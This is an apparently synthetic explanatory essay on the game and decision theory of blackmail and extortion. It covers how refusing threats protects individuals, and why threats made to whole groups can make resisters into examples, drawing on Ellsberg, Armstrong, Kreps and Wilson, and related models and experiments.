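# Whether refusing threats against a group makes resisters the targets of punishment

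## Why is refusing blackmail thought to protect the person who refuses?

In blackmail, extortion and ultimatums, one party demands something and threatens harm if the other refuses. Game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose) and decision theory (the study of what makes a choice rational) both offer a simple argument that the best protection against such demands is a reputation for turning them down. A blackmailer who knows that someone never pays has no reason to approach her. Governments reason in the same way about ransoms. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) sets out the theory that if states stand together and never pay, hostage-taking stops being a way to raise money or win concessions. Some experienced negotiators disagree, and think that refusing to talk repeats old mistakes and gets people killed.

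The argument that refusing blackmail protects the person who refuses is about one blackmailer and one victim. Its implications are much less clear when a single threat is made to a whole population, some of whom will give in, a case Stuart Armstrong named communal blackmail. This section starts with the simple case because the difficulty with groups comes from its assumptions. It uses four terms, none of which implies a moral judgment. The threatener makes the demand, and a target is anyone who receives it. A resister is a target whose policy is to refuse whatever the threat, and a complier is a target who gives in whenever doing so is less bad for them than the threatened harm.

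### Threats, promises and warnings

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to harm an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward one who complies. A promise burdens its maker when it works, because he then owes the reward, whereas a threat burdens its maker only when it fails. If the target refuses, the threatener must either carry out the threat, which would hurt him too, or back down.

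A threat, in the sense that matters here, announces a harm that the speaker would have no reason to inflict if it changed nobody's behaviour. A warning can use the same words, but the speaker would inflict the harm anyway. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that he sues over unpaid rent, and he recovers more by suing than the suit costs him. He is warning her, because he would sue even if he had no hope of changing anyone's behaviour.

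*Blackmail / Extortion*, a glossary entry by Ravid and Raemon on the forum LessWrong, reserves "blackmail" for threats to reveal information and uses "extortion" for the wider class of threats that aim to get something out of someone. Decision theorists often use "blackmail" for both. The distinction matters little here, since the reasoning is the same whether someone threatens to reveal a secret or to do physical harm.

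### Worse than what?

Definitions based on costs and benefits need a point of comparison, and choosing one is difficult. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, philosophical accounts of coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay typically use the target's situation before the demand as a baseline. *Coercive Offers* discusses a formal version that Steiner proposed in 1975. Let *n* be how good things would have been for the target had nobody made the proposal, *a* how good they are if she now does what the proposer wants, and *b* how good they are if she does not. The proposal is a threat when *n* > *a* > *b*, meaning that she would rather never have heard it but is now better off complying than refusing. It is an offer when *a* > *b* = *n*, and a mixture of the two, called a "throffer", when *a* > *n* > *b*. *Coercive Offers* rejects this test on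 the ground that a proposal can be an offer even if the person prefers to decline it, as with a bid of one pound for a house.

That objection can be met, but it is harder to say what the baseline *n* is. Nozick took it to be the normal and expected course of events. According to the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt replied that a merchant who raises his prices also leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt wanted instead to subtract the proposer's contribution and see what remained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue.

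Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* raises a problem for decision theory about how to distinguish blackmail from trade. In blackmail, both of the target's options are worse for her than the default in which the other party leaves her alone, while in trade the deal improves on the default. But in either case the default is no longer available by the time she has to choose, so it is unclear why it should affect her decision. Without an answer, the advice to refuse blackmail and accept trades is nearly empty, because the hard part is telling them apart. Nesov guessed that "blackmail" may just be what it feels like when the mind has already concluded, by reasoning it cannot inspect, that it had better not cooperate.

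Readers of his post proposed several fixes. One suggested asking what the other party would do if he believed the target would not respond to incentives. For example, a stranger who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond is making a threat if he would otherwise have saved the child for free, and an offer if he would otherwise have walked on. The same reader noticed that this test gives people a reason to become callous, so that their threats will pass for offers. Another reader drew the line by whom the target would like the proposer to approach, since she wants a trader to pick her and an extortionist to pick somebody else. A third pointed out that under one payoff-based definition, criminal punishment was a form of blackmail.

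There is no agreed definition, and payoffs alone probably can't supply one. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since both sides do better with a payment than with the worst case. But we can ask whether refusal protects anyone without a definition. We only need someone, such as a kidnapper or a prosecutor, who stands ready to inflict a punishment that would leave them worse off too, in order to change what people do.

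### Ellsberg's game

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture given in March 1959, simplifies blackmail to a game with two moves. The target chooses whether to comply or resist, and the threatener then chooses whether to punish or accept.

In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, Casselman retells Ellsberg's opening example, a New York bank robbery in December 1958. A woman passed a teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money. He handed over $3,420. Casselman gives the teller a loss of 20 if he complies, 100 if he resists and she punishes him, and 0 if he resists and she lets it go. If *p* is the probability that she carries out the threat, his average loss from resisting is 100*p*, so he should resist if *p* is below 1/5 and comply if it is above. Ellsberg called this threshold the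 critical risk. In general it is *d*/*h*, where *d* is what the target loses by complying and *h* is what the target loses if punished.

The threatener must therefore convince the target that *p* is high enough. This can be difficult because once the teller has refused, throwing acid brings in no money and adds to the prison sentence. A teller who thinks one step ahead will see that the robber does better to walk out, and will refuse. Ellsberg described this as a built-in implausibility of threats and listed four ways around it. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, leave the target unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear to be irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler actually was irrational. Slantchev's extreme example of binding is a machine that retaliates automatically and that nobody can stop.

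The argument for refusing starts before the teller has the note, when the threatener is still deciding whether to write one.

### Why a known refusal keeps the threat away

Let *d* = 10 and *h* = 100, and suppose the threatener gains the 10 that a complier loses. Let *c*, his loss from carrying out one punishment, be 40. Suppose also that he has solved Ellsberg's problem, so he will punish a target who refuses his threat.

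| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | −10 | +10 |
| Threat, and the target refuses and suffers the punishment | −100 | −40 |

A threatener who meets a known complier stands to gain 10 by making the threat and 0 by not making it, so he makes it and the complier loses 10. If he meets a known resister, he stands to lose 40 by making the threat, so he doesn't make it and she loses nothing. Her willingness to accept a loss of 100 deters him, so she never has to bear that loss.

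The threatener can be deterred without being certain that she will refuse. If he thinks she will comply with probability *q*, his expected gain from the threat is 10*q* − 40(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 0.8. Because he would lose four times as much by punishing her as he would gain from her compliance, even a moderate suspicion that she will refuse is enough to deter him.

Mistakes matter more to the target. Suppose there is a chance *e* that the blackmailer misjudges a resister, threatens her anyway and carries out the punishment. She then loses 100*e* on average by refusing, while a complier loses 10 for certain, so refusing is still the better policy if *e* is below 1/10. This threshold is again *d*/*h*, but it applies to a different probability. The bank teller considers how likely punishment is once he has received the note, whereas the resister considers how likely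 she is to receive a note and then be punished, given that she is known to refuse.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

The sum above compares policies, meaning rules fixed in advance for a type of situation. Decision theories disagree about what a target should do if a threat arrives anyway and the threatener is bound to carry it out, so that refusing will cost 100 and paying only 10. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences from now on, and since nothing she does now can undo the threat, she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose replacing CDT with functional decision theory (FDT), under which she should treat her decision as the output of a procedure and ask which output would turn out best. If the threatener predicted her by working out what her procedure would do, a different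 output would have meant a different prediction, and perhaps no threat. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she should pick the policy, a complete plan of what to do on each possible observation, that does best as judged before any observation comes in, and follow it even after seeing where it has led. UDT is closely related to FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that in their preferred version of FDT the agent also chooses among policies.

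In one test case, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly, and she runs the program and sends a blackmail letter only if she foresees payment. A target who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would pay after getting the letter, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she sends it. A target who follows functional decision theory (FDT) reasons that if his decision procedure outputs refusal, the blackmailer will have foreseen it and never started the program, so he refuses and gets no letter.

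A follower of CDT would pay for a device that bound him to refuse blackmail if he could get it early enough, so he does not think refusal is a bad policy. The dispute is over whether it makes sense to act as if he were bound when he is not, and critics of FDT say it does not.

FDT recommends refusing blackmail only when people who refuse receive few enough threats, and otherwise recommends paying. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and has a 0.09 per cent chance of wrongly expecting payment from someone who will refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, so the FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. At an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and the agent would pay. (The paper prints this second rate as 0.011 per cent, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

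### What the argument takes for granted

Refusing blackmail protects the target if four conditions hold. The blackmailer must know her policy of refusing and adjust his behaviour to it. He must also gain only from her compliance, and he must not be trying to change anyone else's behaviour.

Economists who study hostage-taking arrived at a similar list. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, modelled when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. According to *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), their result depends on four conditions, all of them suspect in practice: a credible pledge, complete information, terrorists who gain only if negotiation succeeds, and enough spending on deterrence to stop them from capturing anyone.

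Credibility is a problem because a pledge to refuse is easy to keep until someone tests it. A government that has sworn never to negotiate may prefer to pay if the hostages are valuable enough. A threatener who foresees this will expect the government to give in despite its pledge. *Terrorism and game theory* mentions a constitutional amendment as one way to take that choice away from the government.

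A threatener may also know about the policy of refusing and ignore it. He may send everybody the same demand because sorting them is too much trouble. Or he may ignore the policy on purpose. One reader of Nesov's post observed that blackmailers can counter it by not letting predictions about payment affect whether they threaten. A reputation for refusing doesn't deter such a threatener, and a target who can expect the punishment to follow does better to pay and lose 10 than to refuse and lose 100.

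The condition about gains fails whenever the threatener benefits from the punishment itself. A fanatical group may take hostages from a government that it expects to refuse, because even a failed negotiation advertises the cause or produces martyrs. Suppose the publicity from one punishment is worth 50 to the threatener. Punishing a resister then costs him 40 and brings him 50, so she is as profitable to him as a complier. His announcement is then closer to a warning than a threat, and she cannot discourage him by refusing.

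Whether refusal protects the resister also depends on onlookers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the two-player calculation covers a single encounter, but in practice the signal that encounter sends to others can affect what both parties do. This may help the resister if other threateners hear that she does not pay. But other targets may be watching too. If seeing her punished persuades five of them to pay 10 each when they would otherwise have refused, the threatener spends 40 and takes in 50. That gives him a reason to punish her that her refusal does not remove.

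## How can a threat against a whole group turn refusers into examples?

Armstrong made his argument about group threats in a short forum post, *Blackmail, continued*, in October 2014. In a group threat, one threat goes to many targets, and each decides separately whether to give in. His example is plea bargaining in the United States. As he describes it, prosecutors pile on charges until the accused faces an absurdly long sentence, then offer to settle for a lesser charge, which also spares the accused the expense of a trial.

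### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong grants that a publicly known refusal usually keeps blackmailers away. But prosecutors threaten a whole population of defendants, and the practice works because most of them settle, believing that anyone who holds out will get the absurdly long sentence they were threatened with. To maintain that belief, Armstrong says, prosecutors must occasionally find someone who rejects the offer, put her on trial and obtain that sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that she will reject every offer therefore gains no immunity and makes herself available as the example.

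Armstrong describes two worlds in which this problem would not arise. In the first, every defendant follows updateless decision theory (UDT), and so acts on the policy that looks best before any threat arrives. They would all refuse, so no prosecutor would bother to threaten them. In the second, everyone is perfectly rational and can read everyone else's mind. A complier would already know what the prosecutor would do to her if she refused, so she would learn nothing from someone else's long sentence. Prosecutors would therefore have no reason to make examples of resisters. Since real people don't meet either condition, Armstrong concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must, it seems, sometimes give in.

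One of Armstrong's premises is stronger than he needs. A threatener whom everybody obeys may not have to punish anyone. Smith and Varese reached roughly this result in a game-theoretic model of the Mafia, which is the starting point of *The Extortion Relationship* (2016), a simulation study of protection rackets. In their model, violence breaks out only when somebody refuses, so it is a sign that the Mafia lacks full control. Armstrong's conclusion requires only that, when someone does resist, the threatener does better by punishing her than by letting her go. Dal Bó describes a similar incentive in a model of a corrupt judge, who gains from a reputation for sentencing defendants more harshly if they do not bribe her.

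In a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong suggested that the threatener may even hope for a resister. If he has twenty targets and one resists, he carries out a single punishment and gets full compliance from the other nineteen. Otherwise, he might have got twenty grudging and partial payments. It doesn't help the resister to prove that she will never give in, because he isn't punishing her to change her mind.

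### Who is watching

The later post sorts cases by the number of threateners and the number of targets. A government that faces many potential hostage-takers has good reason to refuse, even if refusing does great harm, because giving in would encourage the others. The hostage-taker has no other governments to impress by carrying out his threat. With one threatener and many targets, the incentives are reversed, and the threatener has reason to punish a refuser because the other targets are watching and might still give in. When there are many of both, each side has a reputation to protect, and Armstrong thinks the result is hard to predict.

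In the comments on the 2014 post, a hospital doctor in Finland described a case with many threateners and many targets. Relatives of elderly patients would threaten the doctor with time-consuming complaints or bad press unless a patient who was fit to go home got a place in a nursing home. The doctor had never given in, and had suffered nothing worse than some badmouthing. That is what one would expect if each family has only one relative to place, and so has little reason to make an example of a doctor to frighten others. The doctor suspected that such threats often work in the United States, where enough trials and news stories have gone badly for doctors. If so, American families' threats work because other people have already made examples of doctors.

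Some of the simulated racketeers in *The Extortion Relationship* profit in the same way. The Mafiosi punish shopkeepers who refuse to pay, while the fakers make the same demands but never punish. When shopkeepers could learn from punishments in their neighbourhood, the fakers ended up, on average, 1.2 to 101.7 times as rich as the Mafiosi, because they benefited from the Mafia's reputation without the expense of punishing anyone.

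Carrying out a threat in front of others can also hurt the threatener. If someone threatens to wreck a business deal unless he gets a bigger share, and then does, other potential partners will offer him fewer and worse deals. Armstrong calls this brinkmanship, and thinks it is much easier to resist than extortion. A comment under the later post suggests telling the two apart by asking whether the threatener would still want to go ahead if he knew for certain that this target would refuse and force him to act. If he would, because of the warning it sends to others, the case is extortion in Armstrong's sense.

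By this test, some fairly ordinary commerce is extortion. In an example from the same discussion, a dominant buyer spends $1 to check out each supplier, and no supplier will go below $10. One asks for $10.50. The buyer refuses and publicises the refusal, although finding and paying a replacement will cost at least $11. It therefore spends at least 50 cents more for the sake of its reputation with the other suppliers.

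### Objections from readers

One reader of the 2014 post doubted that prosecutors pay any attention to what kind of person they are threatening. The reader guessed that a standard prosecutor works like a short computer script: threaten many charges, seek a reasonable conviction if the accused pleads guilty, and go for the maximum if she doesn't. If so, nothing she signals will change what the prosecutor does.

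Another reader replied that prosecutors follow the script because it works, perhaps through bosses who reward them for it, so incentives have some influence on them. The response was that the script would still work if only a minority resisted. Prosecutors would take notice only if most defendants credibly refused, or if going for the maximum had noticeable downsides.

Armstrong's conclusion still holds under the script objection, but for a different reason. A prosecutor who follows a script punishes the resister because he punishes everyone who refuses. He would do so even if nobody were watching, so he isn't making an example of anyone.

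Readers also disagreed about how hard it is for a prosecutor to punish refusers. One pointed out that the courts are already overbooked and couldn't cope if most defendants insisted on a trial. The reader who had proposed the script thought this was irrelevant, because the prosecutor has to assemble a case against anyone who refuses, and adding more charges isn't much more work.

The objection that matters most for the rest of the argument is that refusing may not protect UDT agents when they are a small share of the group. Punishing a refuser uses the threatener's resources and can influence only people who respond to punishment. One reader inferred that threats become more attractive as fewer of the targets are UDT agents and more follow causal decision theory (CDT), and so give in once a credible threat has arrived. When somebody proposed that UDT agents set up a mutual defence fund, another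 person replied that they would need to be a significant proportion of the population, since 10 UDT agents alongside 1,000 CDT agents would still be vulnerable. Another reader thought UDT agents could escape at any proportion by proving that they were UDT agents, but the CDT agents would also have to understand why the prosecutor had let the UDT agents off.

### How many refusals make the threat unprofitable?

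Nobody in the discussion worked out what would count as a significant proportion. The model below is the simplest way available to do so, and is an illustration rather than a result from the literature.

Let *N* be the number of targets and *r* the share of them who refuse. The threatener makes the same demand of everyone and punishes every refuser. As in the case of a single target, he gains *d* from each complier and loses *c* on each punishment. His profit is

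*N* × [(1 − *r*)*d* − *rc*].

The threat pays as long as (1 − *r*)*d* is greater than *rc*, which means as long as *r* is below

*r\** = *d* / (*d* + *c*).

With *d* = 10 and *c* = 40, as before, *r\** is 10/50, or 20 per cent, so the threatener makes money if fewer than that share of the targets refuse.

With 10 resisters and 1,000 compliers, the threatener collects 10,000 from the compliers and spends 400 punishing the resisters, so he nets 9,600. Each complier loses 10, while each resister loses 100, the harm *h* that the threatener inflicts on those who refuse. The resisters make up just under 1 per cent of the group, far below the 20 per cent that would have prevented the threat.

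The 20 per cent threshold comes from the same calculation as the single-target case. The threatener went ahead against a single target if he thought she would comply with a probability above 0.8, and he goes ahead against a group if he thinks more than 80 per cent of its members will comply. A resister who is the only target can bring the probability of compliance down to zero by becoming known as someone who refuses, but in a group of 1,010, her refusal lowers the rate of compliance by about a tenth of a percentage point.

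All this assumes that the threatener treats everyone alike. If he knows who the ten resisters are, he could exempt them and keep the full 10,000. Punishing them costs him 400, the equivalent of 40 payments, so he gains from it only if letting them off would lead more than 40 of the 1,000 compliers to stop paying too. Otherwise, he does better to leave the resisters alone, and their reputation protects them. Armstrong's argument therefore holds only if at least that many compliers would stop paying, or if the threatener can't or won't make exceptions.

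### What moves the threshold

The threshold falls as punishment becomes more expensive. The table keeps *d* at 10 and the group at 1,010.

| Cost of one punishment (*c*) | Share of refusals at which the threat breaks even (*r\**) | Fewest refusals that make it lose money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 919 |
| 10 | 50% | 506 |
| 40 | 20% | 203 |
| 100 | 9% | 92 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |

Ten resisters would be enough only if the threatener lost more than 1,000 by punishing one of them, a hundred times what he gets from a complier.

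The readers who argued about trials were in effect arguing about *c*. If a refusal uses scarce court time that the prosecutor would otherwise have saved, *c* is large, and a modest share of refusals could make the practice unworkable. If he would have tried the defendant anyway, carrying out the threat takes only the extra work of seeking a longer sentence, so *c* is close to zero and nearly everyone would have to refuse. The harm *h* doesn't appear in the formula, so a threatener who doubles the harm without any added burden on himself doesn't lower the threshold, and he may frighten more people into giving in.

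The threatener may also have a fixed cost *F*, such as recruiting a gang, that doesn't depend on the number of targets *N*. The threshold is then (*d* − *F*/*N*) / (*d* + *c*). Suppose *F* is 5,050. For a group of 1,010, that is 5 per target, and the threshold drops from 20 to 10 per cent. For a group of 10,100, it is 0.5 per target, and the threshold is 19 per cent. For a group of 505, it is 10 per target, and the threatener makes no profit even if everyone pays.

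Large groups are therefore more exposed than small ones. In *Credible threats in extortion*, Konrad and Skaperdas (1997) found something similar in a model where a gang decides how much to invest up front and its potential victims are unsure how much it chose. With few potential victims, the only equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) has no extortion. When there are many, that equilibrium disappears, and every remaining one involves extortion and some expected loss from violence.

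*The Extortion Relationship* tests the role of *c* in more detail. It simulates 1,000 shopkeepers, a regular payment of 100, and a punishment that costs the Mafia 1, 300 or 1,000. Under the simple formula, the thresholds would be 99, 25 and 9 per cent. But the simulation has no committed resisters. After the Mafia punishes a shopkeeper, he pays until his fear fades, about a hundred time steps later, and then refuses again. In that time he makes three or four payments, enough to fund one punishment at a cost of 300. When a punishment costs 1,000, it uses up ten payments, and the Mafia soon can't afford to punish. More shopkeepers then refuse, which leaves the Mafia with even less money, until everybody refuses.

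In a second version of the simulation, shopkeepers are frightened by punishments nearby as well as their own. At the same cost of 1,000, the racket still collapsed when they noticed only punishments within two squares, but it began to hold when they noticed those three squares away. A single punishment now renewed the fear of many shopkeepers, so the Mafia no longer had to punish each of them. The values of *c* were chosen to bring out different patterns, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of refusal that would defeat a real racket. The results do suggest that *r\** is too hopeful where targets can see what happens to each other, because it includes the cost of punishing every refuser.

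More policing may not always help, even if it makes punishment riskier. In *Extortion*, Konrad and Skaperdas (1998) model gangs that prey on shops and find that the gangs may become more active in response to more police protection.

### One refusal among a thousand

A refusal is pivotal if it decides whether the threat is made. With *c* at 40 and 1,010 targets, the threatener breaks even at 202 refusals and loses money at 203. If he knows how many people will refuse and goes ahead whenever he at least breaks even, one target's refusal is pivotal only if exactly 202 of the other 1,009 refuse.

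This is unlikely even in favourable conditions. Suppose each of the others refuses independently with a probability of one in five, so that the expected number of refusals is at the threshold. The chance that exactly 202 of them refuse is about 3 per cent, and there is a roughly even chance that fewer will refuse and the threat will go ahead whatever she does. If she refuses, she saves 10 when exactly 202 others refuse and loses an extra 90 when fewer do, which averages out to a saving of about 0.3 against a loss of about 44. She would come out ahead only if her refusal were more than nine times as likely to stop the threat as to get her punished.

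If the others refuse with a probability of one in ten, her chance of being pivotal is less than one in a billion billion. In *The evolutionary game of pressure (or interference), resistance and collaboration*, Kolokoltsov (2014) models one big player who puts pressure on many small ones, defined as small because the influence of each becomes negligible as their number grows.

The calculation changes if she cares about the other targets. When exactly 202 of them refuse, her refusal spares those 202 a loss of 100 each and the remaining 807 a loss of 10 each, a total of 28,270. A 3 per cent chance of that is worth nearly 900, twenty times what she risks. An altruist should therefore refuse when the number of refusers is likely to be near the threshold. If it is likely to be far below, she would be punished without protecting anyone.

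A policy that many targets share can be pivotal even when no single refusal is, which is why a population consisting only of UDT agents is safe. The ten UDT agents among 1,000 compliers may well reason alike and refuse together, but they are still 193 refusals short of being pivotal.

Small groups have a better chance of resisting. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, study an attacker who can conquer two potential victims one after the other. They assume that a victim who fights alone does worse than one who surrenders, while two who fight together each do better than by surrendering. If the second victim knows that she is next, she joins the fight. The first victim expects this and fights too, since one ally is enough to make resistance worthwhile in a group of two. Doubt about whether she is a target can keep the second victim out. If the first attack looks like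 a private quarrel, she stays out, and the first victim surrenders.

In this model, a higher cost of attack deters some attackers altogether, but it can also make it easier to pick victims off one by one. A bystander who sees a costly attack may infer that the attacker had a special reason to want that victim. Suppose that the attacker expects the first victim to surrender, that the first victim is worth at least as much to the attacker as the second, and that all combinations of values meeting this condition are equally likely. If an attack costs a tenth of the most that one conquest can bring, the chance that the second victim is also worth attacking is 82 per cent. If it costs half, the chance is 33 per cent. When a threat is made against the whole group, everybody knows they are in danger, but each member is too small a part of the group for her refusal to help the others much.

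### When compliers suffer too

In Armstrong's case, a defendant who settles is safe whatever the other defendants do. Under collective punishment, complying doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose a gang tells the stallholders in a market that it will burn the whole place down unless they all pay. A stallholder who pays may still lose her stall because someone else refused.

If the payment is 10 and the harm is 100, a stallholder who refuses loses 100. If she pays, she loses 10, plus another 100 unless all the others pay. Paying is better only if the chance that all the others pay is above one in ten. Once one stallholder is known to refuse, that chance is zero. Paying then means losing 110 instead of 100, so nobody has a reason to pay, and if the gang can foresee this, it has no reason to make the threat. One public resister can therefore protect a thousand people from collective punishment, but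 if the threat spares those who pay, even ten resisters can't protect themselves.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* raises the same possibility with an example in which a threatener can press a button that destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people. Giving in is less attractive if he may press the button anyway because others refused. Each person may also be tempted to refuse and hope that the others' payments will satisfy him. Both effects make the threat harder to use, though the article leaves open whether splitting one target into many would be a good defence overall.

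Collective punishment also changes the resister's relations with the other targets. If the gang doesn't believe her and goes ahead, each of them loses 100 because of her refusal, so they have good reason to make her pay or to pay on her behalf. Under a threat that spares compliers, they would have no reason to stop her, because they would lose nothing by her refusal.

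## How does a threatener who can punish only a few keep many in line?

The calculations so far assume that the threatener punishes everyone who refuses, but he might not, for two reasons. Like Ellsberg's bank robber, he gains nothing from a target by punishing her once she has refused, so he may prefer to let her go. He may also lack the means, since a prosecutor with time for a few trials can't try a thousand defendants. Economists studied the first problem in the 1970s and 1980s, using examples about shops, and two law professors later studied the second in plea bargaining.

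### The chain-store paradox

A threatener who can punish only a few may punish one target to frighten the rest. The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that this is hard to justify if everyone is rational and nobody doubts what the others want. His example, as Kreps and Wilson (1982) present it in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, is a monopolist facing a series of possible competitors, who decide one after another whether to enter the market. If one enters, the monopolist can put up with it or start a price war that hurts both.

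The same game describes a group threat if entering stands for refusing, staying out for complying, and the price war for punishment. The targets choose one at a time, and each sees what happened to the targets before her.

When the threatener reaches the last target, nobody is left to frighten, so he gains nothing by punishing her. She knows this and refuses. The second-to-last target can work out that the last one will refuse in any case, so the threatener would gain nothing by punishing her either, and she refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, so however many there are, they all refuse and he never punishes anyone. Selten called this the chain-store paradox. If it described real blackmail, prosecutors would have no reason to make an example of anybody, and resisters would be safe.

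### A small doubt about the threatener

Kreps and Wilson point out that targets can rarely be certain what the threatener wants. They suppose there is a small chance that he is tough, meaning he would rather punish a refuser than let her go even if nobody were watching. An ordinary threatener, who would rather not punish, can pass for a tough one as long as he punishes every refuser. The first time he lets someone go, he shows that he isn't tough, and every later target refuses.

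Let *n* be the number of targets who have yet to choose, and let *b* be *d*/*h*, the ratio Ellsberg called the critical risk. Kreps and Wilson show that a target complies if she puts the chance that the threatener is tough above *bⁿ*, and refuses if she puts it below. (In their original model, *b* is a competitor's profit from entering unopposed, on a scale where a price war costs it 1.)

The formula is easiest to follow by starting with the last target. Let *p* be the target's estimate of the chance that the threatener is tough. Only a tough threatener would punish the last target, so she complies if *p* is greater than *b*. With two targets left, an ordinary threatener also has some reason to punish, because doing so may persuade the last target that he is tough. If *p* is below *b*, he punishes just often enough that seeing a punishment raises the last target's estimate to exactly *b*,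 where she is indifferent between complying and refusing. By Bayes' rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, the overall chance of punishment must then be *p*/*b*. The second-to-last target complies if *p*/*b* is greater than *b*, that is, if *p* is greater than *b*². Each additional target multiplies the threshold by *b*.

Suppose complying is half as bad for a target as being punished, so that *b* is 0.5. With ten targets left, the threshold is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A target who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the threatener is tough will therefore comply. She complies mainly because an ordinary threatener, who doesn't like punishing people, would imitate a tough one a little more than half the time with ten targets left, and every time with eleven or more.

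Kreps and Wilson also trace a case in which *b* is 0.5 and the targets begin with a one-in-ten belief that the threatener is tough. As long as nobody has refused, the belief stays at 10 per cent, and the choices look like this:

| Targets left | Belief above which a target complies | Chance that the threatener punishes a refusal | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% | Complies |
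| 5 | 3.1% | 100% | Complies |
| 4 | 6.25% | 80% | Complies |
| 3 | 12.5% | 40% | Refuses |

If there are a hundred targets, the first 97 comply, so the threatener doesn't have to punish any of them. The 98th refuses. If he lets her go, the last two know that he is ordinary and refuse as well. If he punishes her, they raise their estimate of the chance that he is tough to 25 per cent, which leaves the 99th indifferent between complying and refusing.

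Punishment is therefore most certain while many targets are still watching. At the start, the threatener has nearly all of his income to protect, which outweighs the burden of punishing one person, but by the end he has little left to protect. A resister who refuses whatever the odds would do worst if she were threatened early, when even a threatener who hates punishing would punish her without hesitation. She would have a fair chance of escaping punishment if she were threatened near the end.

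Selten's result that the threatener collects nothing depends on the targets being certain that he is ordinary. If they have even a slight doubt, his average income per target approaches the full payment as the number of targets grows. The game has other equilibria, including some in which a punishment makes the targets think he is less likely to be tough. Kreps and Wilson set those aside as implausible and show that the remaining equilibrium is essentially unique.

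### How the costs enter

The harm *h* didn't appear in the formula for *r\**, the share of refusals above which a group threat loses money, but it matters a good deal here. Doubling *h* lowers *b* from 0.5 to 0.25 and the belief needed to keep ten targets in line from about one in a thousand to less than one in a million.

The exact formula assumes that a punishment costs the threatener less than one payment brings in. In the earlier example, a punishment costs him 40 (*c*) and a payment brings in only 10 (*d*). Kreps and Wilson report that the same pattern holds in such cases. He is certain to punish while many targets are left, and they comply, though play near the end is more complicated. With three targets left, punishing would cost him 40 and bring in at most 30, so he lets a refuser go unless he is tough.

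The threatener must also care enough about later payments. If he values each payment at only 80 per cent of the one before it, even an endless line of future compliers is worth 40 to him (8 + 6.4 + 5.12 and so on). If he is any less patient, he can never recover what he loses by punishing, so he lets the first refuser go. A prosecutor who expects to leave his post soon should therefore be less dangerous to refuse than one who has just arrived, unless his successor inherits his reputation.

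### When everyone can see that he is bluffing

Armstrong thought that making examples would be pointless if people could read one another's minds. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that all the targets may know the threatener dislikes punishing and still comply, if each is unsure whether the others know it. He may then punish someone who knows he dislikes it, to protect his reputation with the rest. To remove his motive for making examples, every target must know that he dislikes punishing, know that the others know it, know that they know that she knows it, and so on without end. Milgrom and Roberts work this argument out precisely in a companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), which treats many of the same issues with more institutional detail.

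The targets in these models have no reputations of their own. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson have the monopolist face a single opponent repeatedly, and this opponent may prefer fighting to giving way. Both sides now have reputations to defend, and the result is a war of attrition. In every round, each side has only a small chance of giving in, because whoever gives in does worse for the rest of the game. A threatener who is only pretending to be tough will eventually yield to an opponent who really does prefer to fight.

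A resister who meets the same racketeer every month may eventually get him to give up, but a defendant who faces a prosecutor only once can't do the same, because they will have no later dealings in which her stubbornness could benefit her. The prosecutor will, however, go on to deal with other defendants.

### Students in a laboratory

In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had students at Princeton play this game for money. One student, the defender, met either four or eight challengers in turn. One defender in three was "committed", with payoffs that made fighting profitable in itself. The other defenders earned 300 points if a challenger stayed out. If a challenger entered, they earned 160 for backing down and 70 for fighting. The challengers knew the odds but not which kind of defender they were facing.

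In theory, an uncommitted defender with eight challengers should always fight the first three, who should therefore stay out. But the great majority of first challengers came in, and most uncommitted defenders backed down against them. The defenders then fought more often in the middle of the game and kept fighting up to the next-to-last round, when it was no longer worthwhile. Those who faced eight challengers were no more likely to fight early than those who faced four, and in the first round they were 24 percentage points less likely to. Several students who backed down explained that 160 was more than 70, but this compares the payoffs for only a single round.

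The experiment supports the basic claim that people consider onlookers when deciding whether to punish. In a follow-up with only one round, and so no later challengers to deter, uncommitted defenders fought just 8 per cent of the time. Fighting also worked as a deterrent, since challengers were significantly more likely to challenge a defender they had seen back down. The theory's prediction about timing was less accurate. With practice, defenders fought more often in the early rounds, but even after several repetitions about half of those with eight challengers gave way to the first. Resisting first may therefore be safer than the theory predicts, and resisting late more dangerous.

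### Governments and separatists

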